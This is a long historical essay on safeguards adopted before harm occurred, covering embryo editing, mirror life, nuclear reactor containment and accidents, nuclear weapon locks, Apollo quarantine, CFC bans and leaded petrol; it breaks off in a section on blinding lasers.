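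In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had raised his own money and used forged ethics papers. Several American scientists knew his plans, but none stopped him. The 2015 statement was meant as a safeguard before any harm occurred, but it failed to prevent the births. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later responded to the case by making it a crime to implant edited embryos.

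The statement did not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met. In 2017 a report from the American national academies set out circumstances in which editing embryos might be acceptable, and He Jiankui argued that his work satisfied them. Almost nobody else agreed, but no official body was responsible for checking this before he went ahead.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. All known life has right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to fight it off. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to stop it.

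In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror life (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, said that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology and that it was probably 10 to 30 years away. Their warning came much earlier in the technology's development than Berg's, which came when other laboratories were already asking for the materials.

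The response has been broad but mostly voluntary. In 2025 a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder went no further than adding the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders.

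The July 2026 American policy went further and barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. This is a safeguard adopted in anticipation of harm, but it does not bind private laboratories or other countries. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life, which was still hypothetical.

Not everyone thinks the danger is real. Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* quotes David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, who points to animal studies in which short mirror-image proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. Researchers can test both claims without making anything close to a living mirror cell, and at least one organisation is offering grants for this work.

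Deciding where to stop is harder, and scientists have not agreed on a line. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, would make them easier to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, a scientist who works on mirror proteins, wants the line drawn well short of the danger, so that crossing it "a little bit" would not put the world at risk.

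### What held a pause together

The pauses that worked needed the agreement of only a few laboratories. In 1974 the methods were new, and scientists often had to ask another laboratory for the plasmids. Only a few groups could do the flu experiments. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and fertility clinics had the other equipment He Jiankui needed. But a pause can fail even when few groups are involved. Only two had made the crucial neutron measurements in March 1939, and Szilard still couldn't get them to delay publication, because each thought the other would publish first.

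Funding seems to matter more. Most of the laboratories that observed the 1974 moratorium depended on public grants, and after 1976 the NIH could withhold them. There was also very little commercial interest yet. Genentech, the first big company based on recombinant DNA, was founded in the year the NIH guidelines came out. He Jiankui had private money, so public funders had much less influence over him. The American ban on funding mirror life would likewise have much less influence over privately funded researchers.

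Journals can help hold back work when scientists mainly want credit. Szilard's plan in 1939 and Breit's in 1940 both let scientists who withheld a paper keep their claim to have been first. Breit's plan worked partly because he recruited the editors directly and partly because the war had changed people's minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Journals have no such power over someone who doesn't need them, such as He Jiankui, who announced his results on YouTube.

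People are also more willing to stop if they know how they can start again. The 1974 letter called for a conference, which produced provisional guidelines matching types of experiment to levels of containment. The flu researchers first promised to stop for just 60 days. The 2015 statement on genome editing called for "broad societal consensus", which nobody knew how to measure. Similarly, the 2025 statement on mirror life does not specify who would judge whether the research was convincing.

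With so few cases, it is hard to tell which of these conditions matters most. The recombinant DNA moratorium met nearly all of them, but it was also meant to be short and involved scientists who mostly knew each other. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a pause could last ten years when people stood to make a lot of money by breaking it.

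## Physical barriers built before the first operation

Unlike a moratorium, which works only while people keep to it, a physical barrier can keep working when people are careless or mistaken. Engineers can also install it before a machine first runs. It is hard to know whether a barrier is strong enough, because a full test could mean causing a disaster. American power reactors are the best-documented case because an accident in 1979 tested their barriers.

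### Keeping reactors at a distance

Edward Teller, who had helped work out whether a bomb could ignite the air, was the first chairman of the reactor safety committee at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He thought reactors were too dangerous for trial and error. A mistake in building a car might kill up to ten people, but a large release of radioactivity could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and guard against it, and rejected their analysis if its members could think of a worse one. The first engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, but hardly anyone had any. The engineer resigned after one meeting and said he was too busy.

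At first the main safeguard was distance. By 1948 the committee had a formula for the area around a reactor that its owner had to control and keep empty:

R = 0.01√P

R is the radius in miles, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, would escape in a cloud with no building to hold them in. Even with time allowed for evacuation, someone at the edge of the area would receive about 300 roentgens, enough to cause severe radiation sickness and kill some people.

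A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed to sit in an empty circle with a radius of one mile, and the area of the circle rose in direct proportion to the reactor's power. A modern plant produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. That is 300 times as much heat, so the plant would need 300 times as much land, or about 940 square miles, in a circle with a radius of just over 17 miles.

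The AEC could find that much land for its own reactors. On the committee's advice, it moved one from the outskirts of Chicago to the Idaho desert, although Morone and Woodhouse estimate that it was only about a tenth the size of a 1980s power reactor. But power companies wanted to build near their customers because long transmission lines were expensive. According to an early siting paper, now in the files of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), companies put containment vessels around power reactors because adequate distances "are not feasible".

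The idea of containment came from a General Electric laboratory near Schenectady, New York, whose scientists did not want to move their reactor to Idaho. The committee had accepted a site nearby "unenthusiastically", so the scientists offered to enclose the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. They designed it to survive an explosion in the core followed by a chemical fire. Containment therefore began partly as a way to avoid building reactors in remote places. It could still be a good safeguard, but if it failed, far more people would be living nearby than at a remote site.

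### Barriers and backups

By the late 1950s a power reactor had several barriers, one inside another. The fuel was a ceramic that trapped most of the fission products, and a metal tube called the cladding sealed it in. A thick steel vessel and its pipes held the fuel and the cooling water. A containment building surrounded all of this.

Engineers also borrowed methods from the navy's submarine reactors. A submarine has no room for a large containment building and its crew can't evacuate, so the designers had concentrated on preventing accidents. They made parts stronger than necessary and duplicated the important ones. The AEC required power reactors to have two independent outside electricity supplies, spare pumps, and more than one way to insert the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Reactors also needed emergency cooling, because fission products keep giving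 off heat after the chain reaction stops. In a 3,000-megawatt reactor, this heat is about 200 megawatts at first, enough to melt the fuel if the water boils away.

To decide how strong the containment had to be, regulators imagined a "maximum credible accident" in which a large cooling pipe broke and the fuel melted. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from a town, while assuming that every safety device would work would have allowed them anywhere. Under criteria drafted in 1960, about 16 percent of the fission products would reach the containment, which would leak 0.1 percent a day. The owner had to control enough land that someone at its edge would receive no more than 25 rem in the first two hours, about a twelfth of the dose allowed for in the 1948 formula.

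The AEC's staff admitted that some of these figures were arbitrary. The safety committee worried that precise numbers would make the public think the experts were more certain than they were, and it wanted the staff to publish the figures in technical papers instead. The AEC adopted site criteria in 1962 anyway, because companies needed to know in advance which sites it would accept.

All of this depended on the containment holding, which became less certain as reactors grew in the mid-1960s. Companies ordered 21 reactors in 1966 that were about six times as powerful as the largest then running. If the core of one melted, it might burn through the steel vessel and then the containment floor. Nobody knew how to build a containment that would certainly survive this, so in 1967 the AEC decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns. It required much larger emergency cooling systems, with a spare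 for each pump and tanks that emptied into the core automatically when the pressure fell.

Prevention was much harder to regulate. With reliable containment, regulators only needed to know how bad an accident could get. Now they had to think of every way an accident could start, and there was always another possibility to consider. The AEC estimated in 1974 that a reactor due to open in the early 1980s would take 8.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build, compared with 3.5 for one opening in the early 1970s. The industry complained that many of the changes behind this increase did nothing for safety.

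### What early accidents taught

In another early paper held by the NRC, reactor experts conceded that "a great enough fool" could defeat any system. Several accidents at experimental and military reactors soon showed how this could happen, so designers had actual failures to study as well as theory.

In December 1952, operator mistakes and faulty control rods caused a power surge at NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River in Canada. The surge wrecked the core and flooded the basement with radioactive water. In 1955, part of the core of EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho, melted during a deliberate test with the coolant pumps off, after an operator used a slow shutdown method instead of the fast one. Nobody died in either accident. Both showed that a reactor needs a fast shutdown that does not depend on the operator making the right choice.

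The second Idaho accident, in January 1961, was worse. A steam explosion at SL-1, a small army reactor, killed its crew of three after one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. Designers later had to ensure that a reactor would stay shut down with any one rod fully withdrawn. The SL-1 building was not designed as a pressure-tight containment, but the site was so remote that the public received very little radiation.

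Britain's two military reactors at Windscale released their cooling air through chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters to the chimneys before the reactors started up, and engineers who thought them a waste of money called them Cockcroft's Folly. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire. The filters trapped much of the radioactive dust but not most of the iodine, and the authorities had to destroy milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Estimates of the resulting cancer deaths range from about 30 to more than 100.

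The United States built containment around reactors before the Windscale fire, the first reactor accident to harm the public. But isolating reactors had let engineers learn from small failures while most of the risk fell on the operators, and it did not protect the three men killed at SL-1.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began before dawn on 28 March 1979, when maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The chain reaction stopped automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

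Cooling water boiled away through the open valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. When steam in the pipes made the main pumps shake, the operators turned them off. By the time someone realised what was wrong and closed a second valve, the top of the core was dry.

In 1988, Morone and Woodhouse reported that it was still debated whether any fuel had melted at Three Mile Island. Inspections have since shown that about half the core melted and that roughly 20 tons of it flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel. The vessel held, and so did the containment building, even when hydrogen from the overheated cladding exploded inside it on the afternoon of the accident. The pressure reached a little under half of what the building was designed to withstand.

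Some radioactive gas escaped, mostly from contaminated water that had flowed through pipes into another building. The average dose to people nearby was tiny, about a thousandth of a rem. A commission appointed by President Carter expected a "negligible effect" on physical health and thought the main harm was mental distress. It judged that the containment and the rock beneath it would probably have held back most of the radioactivity even if the core had melted through the vessel.

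This is good evidence for containment, but not for the strategy regulators were following at the time. They had assumed since the late 1960s that they could prevent meltdowns, and by the 1970s they had stopped considering meltdowns when licensing a plant. When prevention failed, containment, the older safeguard, protected the public.

The designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, assuming that a reactor able to survive that could survive anything smaller. They had not foreseen that operators might misread a small leak and turn off the emergency cooling. Almost exactly this had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators cut the emergency cooling. But that reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors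 wrote memos urging clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there, in which the containment worked.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl's reactors were designed differently from American ones. In an American power reactor, water cools the fuel and also slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. If the water boils away, the chain reaction stops. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbed them. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons than liquid water, so at low power the reaction could speed up as the water boiled. The control rods also had graphite tips, which could briefly raise the power as the rods went in.

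On 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators were running a test at low power, with the emergency cooling off and nearly all the control rods out. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The reactor had only an ordinary industrial building over it. The core lay open to the air and burned for about ten days. Soviet engineers had noticed at another plant in 1983 that the rods' graphite tips could raise the power as the rods entered the core, but they had not fixed the problem or properly warned Chernobyl's operators.

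*Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (2004) estimates about 30,000 possible deaths from cancer. In 2005, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected about 4,000. The higher estimate includes tiny doses to a much larger population and assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose.

The Soviet reactor design used at Chernobyl could run out of control in a way that American power reactors could not. This difference from Three Mile Island was more important than Chernobyl's lack of a containment, since an American containment might not have survived Chernobyl's explosion.

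The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had containments, emergency cooling and backup generators. They shut down properly after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose owner had planned for a height of less than six metres. The water flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power, much of it in basements. Three cores melted, and hydrogen leaked out of the containments and exploded, blowing apart the buildings around them.

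TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but its managers asked for more research instead of building higher defences. Backup systems greatly improve safety only if they fail for different reasons, and at Fukushima one wave could disable nearly all of them. Nobody died of radiation sickness after the 2011 accident, but Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the evacuation and the hardship that followed it.

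### Locks on nuclear weapons

The barriers on a reactor protect mainly against accidents and mistakes. In the early 1960s the United States began adding a barrier against deliberate use to its nuclear weapons. Under American law only the president could authorise their use, but by then many were in Europe, ready to go on NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured the bases with members of Congress in 1960. At one he saw allied planes loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle.

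Agnew promoted a coded switch inside the weapon that would block its arming circuits. Two people would each know part of the code, and no one holding the weapon could set it off without the code. According to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*, President Kennedy doubted that the existing arrangements were legal. He and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

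Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him the options in May 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both the memo and Kennedy's order. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a deranged individual
- satisfy the legal and political need for American control
- stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis
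- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force

He thought the available locks would help greatly with the first and third. They could not fully achieve the last unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The cheapest option covered only a few missiles and the allied aircraft on alert. The widest covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. It would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest option on 6 June.

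The devices became known as permissive action links. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes strong opposition from the armed forces, who resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would jam in a war. Generals changed their minds when they saw that they could put locked weapons near the front line without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

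The locks still spread slowly. The U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme the highest national priority that March. In August the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles in the United States until a feasibility report was ready. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock, and in 1981 half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks. Missiles on submarines had no comparable system until the 1990s.

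A safeguard can also be in place but provide no protection. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with a panel permanently set to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Blair answered by quoting the instruction in the Air Force's 1973 manual to keep the switches at 00000000, and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. His evidence is convincing. The Air Force introduced real codes because it wanted to relax its rule that the two crew members watch each other, so that one could sleep on duty.

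*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin 2004) does not count the Minuteman panel as a permissive action link, because the panel controlled the missile and not the warhead. It also argues that the locks had nothing to do with stopping America's own launch officers. Worry about allies and capture probably mattered most, but Wiesner's memo mentions unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces", and Kennedy chose an option that covered both.

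Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority, so these locks came before the first serious harm. Showing that they prevented it is much harder. Thousands of weapons went without effective locks for years and nobody misused them, so guards, rules and the good sense of soldiers must have provided much of the protection. The danger was still real. Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff in 1974 between the army and the air force of either Greece or Turkey over American nuclear weapons. That risk justified spending $23 million on the locks, even if they were never needed.

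### Quarantine for the Moon

When NASA was planning the Apollo landings, nobody knew for certain that the Moon was lifeless. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1962 of a remote chance that astronauts would bring back organisms able to destroy life on Earth. Scientists at a conference in 1964 agreed that anything returning from the Moon should be quarantined. They doubted that any quarantine could hold microbes forever, and hoped only to delay them until someone found a countermeasure.

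NASA built a large laboratory in Houston to quarantine the astronauts and rocks returning from the Moon. NASA slides show that the quarantine officially began as soon as the crew left the Moon. The astronauts were to move from their capsule into a sealed trailer on the recovery ship, then into the laboratory, and stay there until three weeks had passed. Air pressure inside was lower than outside, as in high-containment biology laboratories. Technicians handled the rocks through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets, and exposed plants and animals to moon dust to see whether they fell ill.

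The historian Dagomar Degroot found in the archives that the Apollo 11 quarantine had failed at almost every stage. NASA had first planned to keep the capsule sealed until it was aboard the ship, but dropped the plan because the astronauts might suffocate or drown. Instead, the capsule vented air during its descent in July 1969, and the crew opened the hatch at sea. If the capsule had carried organisms able to breed in the ocean, "we would have been toast", according to John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*.

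The laboratory did no better. An inspection in December 1968 found 140 deficiencies, and during a rehearsal the following March every laboratory in the building failed to contain its test material. After Apollo 11 returned, gloves tore and a steriliser sprayed workers with contaminated liquid. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to be quarantined. Containment mattered most if an astronaut became seriously ill, but the emergency plan would then have moved the astronaut out of quarantine to a hospital.

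NASA had some excuse for not sealing the capsule, since doing so would have put three people in immediate danger to guard against microbes that probably didn't exist. Telling the public that the precautions were thorough is harder to defend, because NASA's own officials knew they were not.

There were no lunar microbes, and NASA dropped the quarantine in 1971, after Apollo 14, according to a timeline from the National Academies. The quarantine "looked like a success", Degroot concluded, "only because it was not needed". The lack of an outbreak could not show that the quarantine would have failed against real microbes, but the torn gloves and failed rehearsals did. NASA knew about these problems before and during the mission, but most of the public learned how bad they were only when Degroot published his findings in 2023.

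## Restricting products and weapons because of a predicted harm

A legal restriction takes a product or weapon away from the people who make or use it, whereas a containment building lets a power company keep running its reactor. Those people can fairly object that the product or weapon has not hurt anyone yet. Governments responded to this objection very differently for two products that the American chemist Thomas Midgley helped introduce. Several restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when the evidence against them was a theory and some early tests. American officials let leaded petrol stay on the market after experts had warned them about it, and the world took almost a century to get rid of it.

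### The chlorine theory

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. DuPont began making them in 1930 as refrigerants, and they seemed unusually safe because they do not burn or poison people and react with few other substances. Manufacturers later used them to push the contents out of spray cans. By 1970 people were releasing about 500,000 tonnes of the two main kinds each year, compared with a total of about 30,000 tonnes from 1930 to 1948.

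In 1973 a survey of the atmosphere found that almost all of these CFCs were still there. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published a theory about where they would end up. CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. That light would be strong enough to split off chlorine atoms, which would then react with the ozone:

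Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground. Molina and Rowland expected every 1 percent loss of ozone to cause 2 percent more skin cancer.

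Americans had already heard of the ozone layer because of a dispute over supersonic airliners. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from 500 of them could destroy up to half of the world's ozone. Congress refused to fund an American supersonic airliner that year, though it worried more about noise and cost than about ozone.

Other scientists quickly tested parts of the new theory. Morone and Woodhouse describe balloon flights in 1975 that detected CFCs in the stratosphere in about the predicted amounts. Above nine miles the amounts fell, as expected if sunlight was breaking the CFCs down. Laboratory tests showed that ultraviolet light released chlorine from CFCs. Measurements from aircraft and balloons also showed more hydrochloric acid high in the stratosphere than lower down, which suggested that the chlorine came from something breaking down at that height.

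Ozone levels vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, so most scientists thought they could not detect a human-caused loss until it reached about 5 percent. By then it would be too late to stop the loss quickly, because one of the main CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century.

### Banning spray cans

Within about a year, the industry accepted that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there, but it still wanted proof of damage before any regulation. American sales of more than $400 million a year were at stake. The American Chemical Society complained that a restriction would be "the first regulation to be based entirely on an unverified scientific prediction". In June 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* promising to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard.

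In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act if CFCs could "reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare, a lower standard than proof of harm. The EPA banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned them. Spray cans were a large use of CFCs and the easiest to replace, because pumps, sticks or other propellants could be used instead. Many American manufacturers had begun switching before the ban. The EPA did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators, partly because manufacturers said they had no economic substitute.

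The spray-can ban is a clear example of an anticipatory safeguard, but it achieved less than its supporters hoped. Joe Farman, a British scientist who wrote the ozone chapter in the European Environment Agency's first volume of late lessons, could not easily find the ban's effect in the figures for CFC releases, which had already fallen because of a slump in trade. Makers of plastic foam soon used as much CFC as the ban had saved. In 1980 European governments agreed to cut spray-can use by 30 percent and freeze production capacity, but most factories were already running well below capacity. That year the EPA also proposed a limit on total American production. It received about 2,000 formal complaints, many from a coalition of some 500 companies, and never imposed the limit.

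Meanwhile, the predicted ozone loss was shrinking. In 1979 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, estimated that continued use at current rates would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the world's ozone. By early 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. Anyone judging the ban then could reasonably have suspected a false alarm.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

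In May 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling sharply every spring. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low readings, but its software had marked them as suspect. Scientists had expected the first losses to appear high above the tropics, and any change near the poles to be slow. Their models had left out reactions on particles in very cold polar clouds that turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone quickly. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine would destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted where the worst damage would appear or how fast.

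In March 1985, two months before Joe Farman and his colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to little more than research and sharing information. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the protocol an application of the precautionary principle. Farman disagreed, arguing that events had overtaken the negotiators.

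| Step | Date | What people knew about ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on most CFC spray cans | 1978 | Tests supported the theory, but nobody had detected a loss |
| European limits | 1980 | Still no detected loss |
| Vienna Convention | March 1985 | Farman's results were not yet public |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | Severe Antarctic loss, with growing evidence that chlorine caused it |
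| London amendments, adding a full phase-out of CFCs | 1990 | Scientists agreed that chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals were the main cause |

If the harm is ozone loss, only the early restrictions came before it, and the Montreal Protocol was a reaction. But the lawmakers of the 1970s cared about ozone loss mainly because it would hurt people, and skin cancer takes roughly 30 to 40 years to develop after the exposure that causes it. So the Protocol also came before most of the harm to people. I think this is the fairer description, as long as it mentions that governments agreed to large cuts only after they knew about the ozone hole.

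The estimated damage avoided is very large. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that, without any restrictions, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe might have quadrupled by 2100. Under the Protocol as governments first signed it, rates would still have doubled. Under the stricter version of 1992, the increase would peak at about 10 percent around 2060. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In that simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The EPA estimates that the strengthened Protocol will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

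These models compare the Protocol with a world in which nobody ever restricts CFCs, however severe the damage becomes. Governments would probably have acted at some point, so the figures overstate what people gained by acting in 1987 rather than ten or twenty years later. A delay would still have been very harmful, because the CFCs released in the meantime would have gone on destroying ozone for decades.

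### Substitutes

The Option Space credits the speed of the agreement partly to DuPont, which had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs and so went from opposing regulation to supporting it. But the alternatives were less ready than this suggests. DuPont had cut back its research on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if there was enough demand. Regulation created that demand, so the prospect of a ban helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable.

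It also helped that thirteen groups of companies made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs, and that they were content to close old factories if they had time to profit from the replacements. The Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The fund had spent more than $1 billion by the end of 1999.

Farman thought this arrangement was too favorable to the industry. Much of the CFC in use leaked because of careless work, so the world needed less of the replacements than it bought. One group of replacements, the HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though much less, and governments then had to pay to phase them out as well. Another group, the HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but contribute strongly to global warming, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back.

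### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Midgley discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Knock happens when fuel burns too suddenly in the cylinder. It limits how tightly an engine can compress the fuel before lighting it, and tighter compression gets more work out of each gallon. General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont all had a stake in the new business, which sold the additive as "Ethyl" and left out the word "lead".

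The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, Midgley replied that it had given the matter "very serious consideration", though without collecting experimental data, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

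In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and become violent. Five died within days, and about 35 others had severe symptoms. Workers had also died at two other plants. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal tests that seemed to show no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Ethyl company had the right to comment on and approve drafts. Critics, including the dean of Harvard's medical school, said the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

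The company suspended sales in the spring of 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May. The United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record the arguments in detail. The Surgeon General began by telling the delegates that no federal law would let him restrict leaded petrol even if they found it harmful; only states and cities could do that.

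Most of the dead had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead. Almost everyone agreed that factories could make it more safely, and the company had already stopped sending the concentrate to filling stations. It was harder to know what small amounts of lead from exhaust would do to everyone else over many years. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting the additive in all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year. Before sales resumed, he wanted proof that this was not poisonous. At the peak, the country released at least four times that much lead a year.

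Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated how much lead a person would breathe in on a busy street. He already had measurements showing that carbon monoxide from exhaust made up about one part in 10,000 of the air there. Someone who breathed 4,500 litres of that air in ten hours would take in 0.45 litres of carbon monoxide. Cars burning leaded petrol would give off about one milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of the gas, so the person would also inhale about half a milligram of lead. According to an earlier authority, one milligram a day would almost certainly poison someone. Henderson's estimate was rough, and some of the lead would stick in the exhaust pipe, but the estimated dose left very little margin for people who already had lead in their bodies.

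Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl company, called its lead additive for gasoline an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil last longer. He said that fears did not justify abandoning it and that only "proof of the facts" should stop it. The company's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, sales would stop "from that moment". DuPont made much the same promise about CFCs fifty years later. Such a promise lets a product stay on sale until somebody else has paid for the research and the harm is large enough to measure.

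A Pennsylvania health official raised a better objection, asking how a committee could find out what leaded petrol did to garage workers if nobody was selling it. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, answered that researchers could supply a few garages for tests without general sales resuming. This was a workable way around the Collingridge dilemma, but the conference did not insist on it. A draft resolution called for sales to stop until a committee of experts had reported. The company objected, and in the final version the conference instead praised the company for deciding to stop temporarily.

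The committee took about seven months and examined 252 people. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided there were proper regulations. It warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed that year. The conference had effectively accepted that critics must prove harm, but the Public Health Service did not do the long-term research, and nobody independent had the money to do it. For the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the studies of leaded petrol.

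Kehoe, who ran an industry-funded laboratory, kept finding lead in people who had supposedly had no contact with it, and he concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors had, so the people Kehoe had used as an unexposed comparison group were contaminated too.

The United States began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s. New cars also needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving that lead from petrol had already harmed people. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) estimates that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded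 petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. The figure is approximate, but the link between petrol and lead in people's blood is very well established. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that average lead levels in Americans' blood closely tracked the decline in leaded petrol use after 1976. Officials did not act on the warning in time to protect the public, even though the workers' deaths had given them a second chance.

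The warnings about lead in 1925 rested on better evidence of harm to people than the warnings about CFCs did in 1977. Doctors had studied lead poisoning for at least a century, while nobody had ever seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer. A big difference between the two cases was that in 1977 a federal agency had the legal power to act on a reasonable expectation of harm, and in 1925 none did. Independent scientists had also tested the ozone theory within a year or so, often with government money.

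Money also mattered. Alcohol stopped knock too, and in 1921 Midgley had driven a car on a blend of 30 percent alcohol. But alcohol cost more, and the companies behind Ethyl stood to make much less from it. By 1925 Midgley was saying that tetraethyl lead was the only material that would work. DuPont, by contrast, could expect to sell the replacements for CFCs.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Weapons are harder to restrict than products, because a government that gives one up may worry that its enemies will not. A laser can blind a person because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. Even a low-powered beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A soldier could carry a laser that did this silently and from far away. By the early 1990s, both the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage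 eyes.

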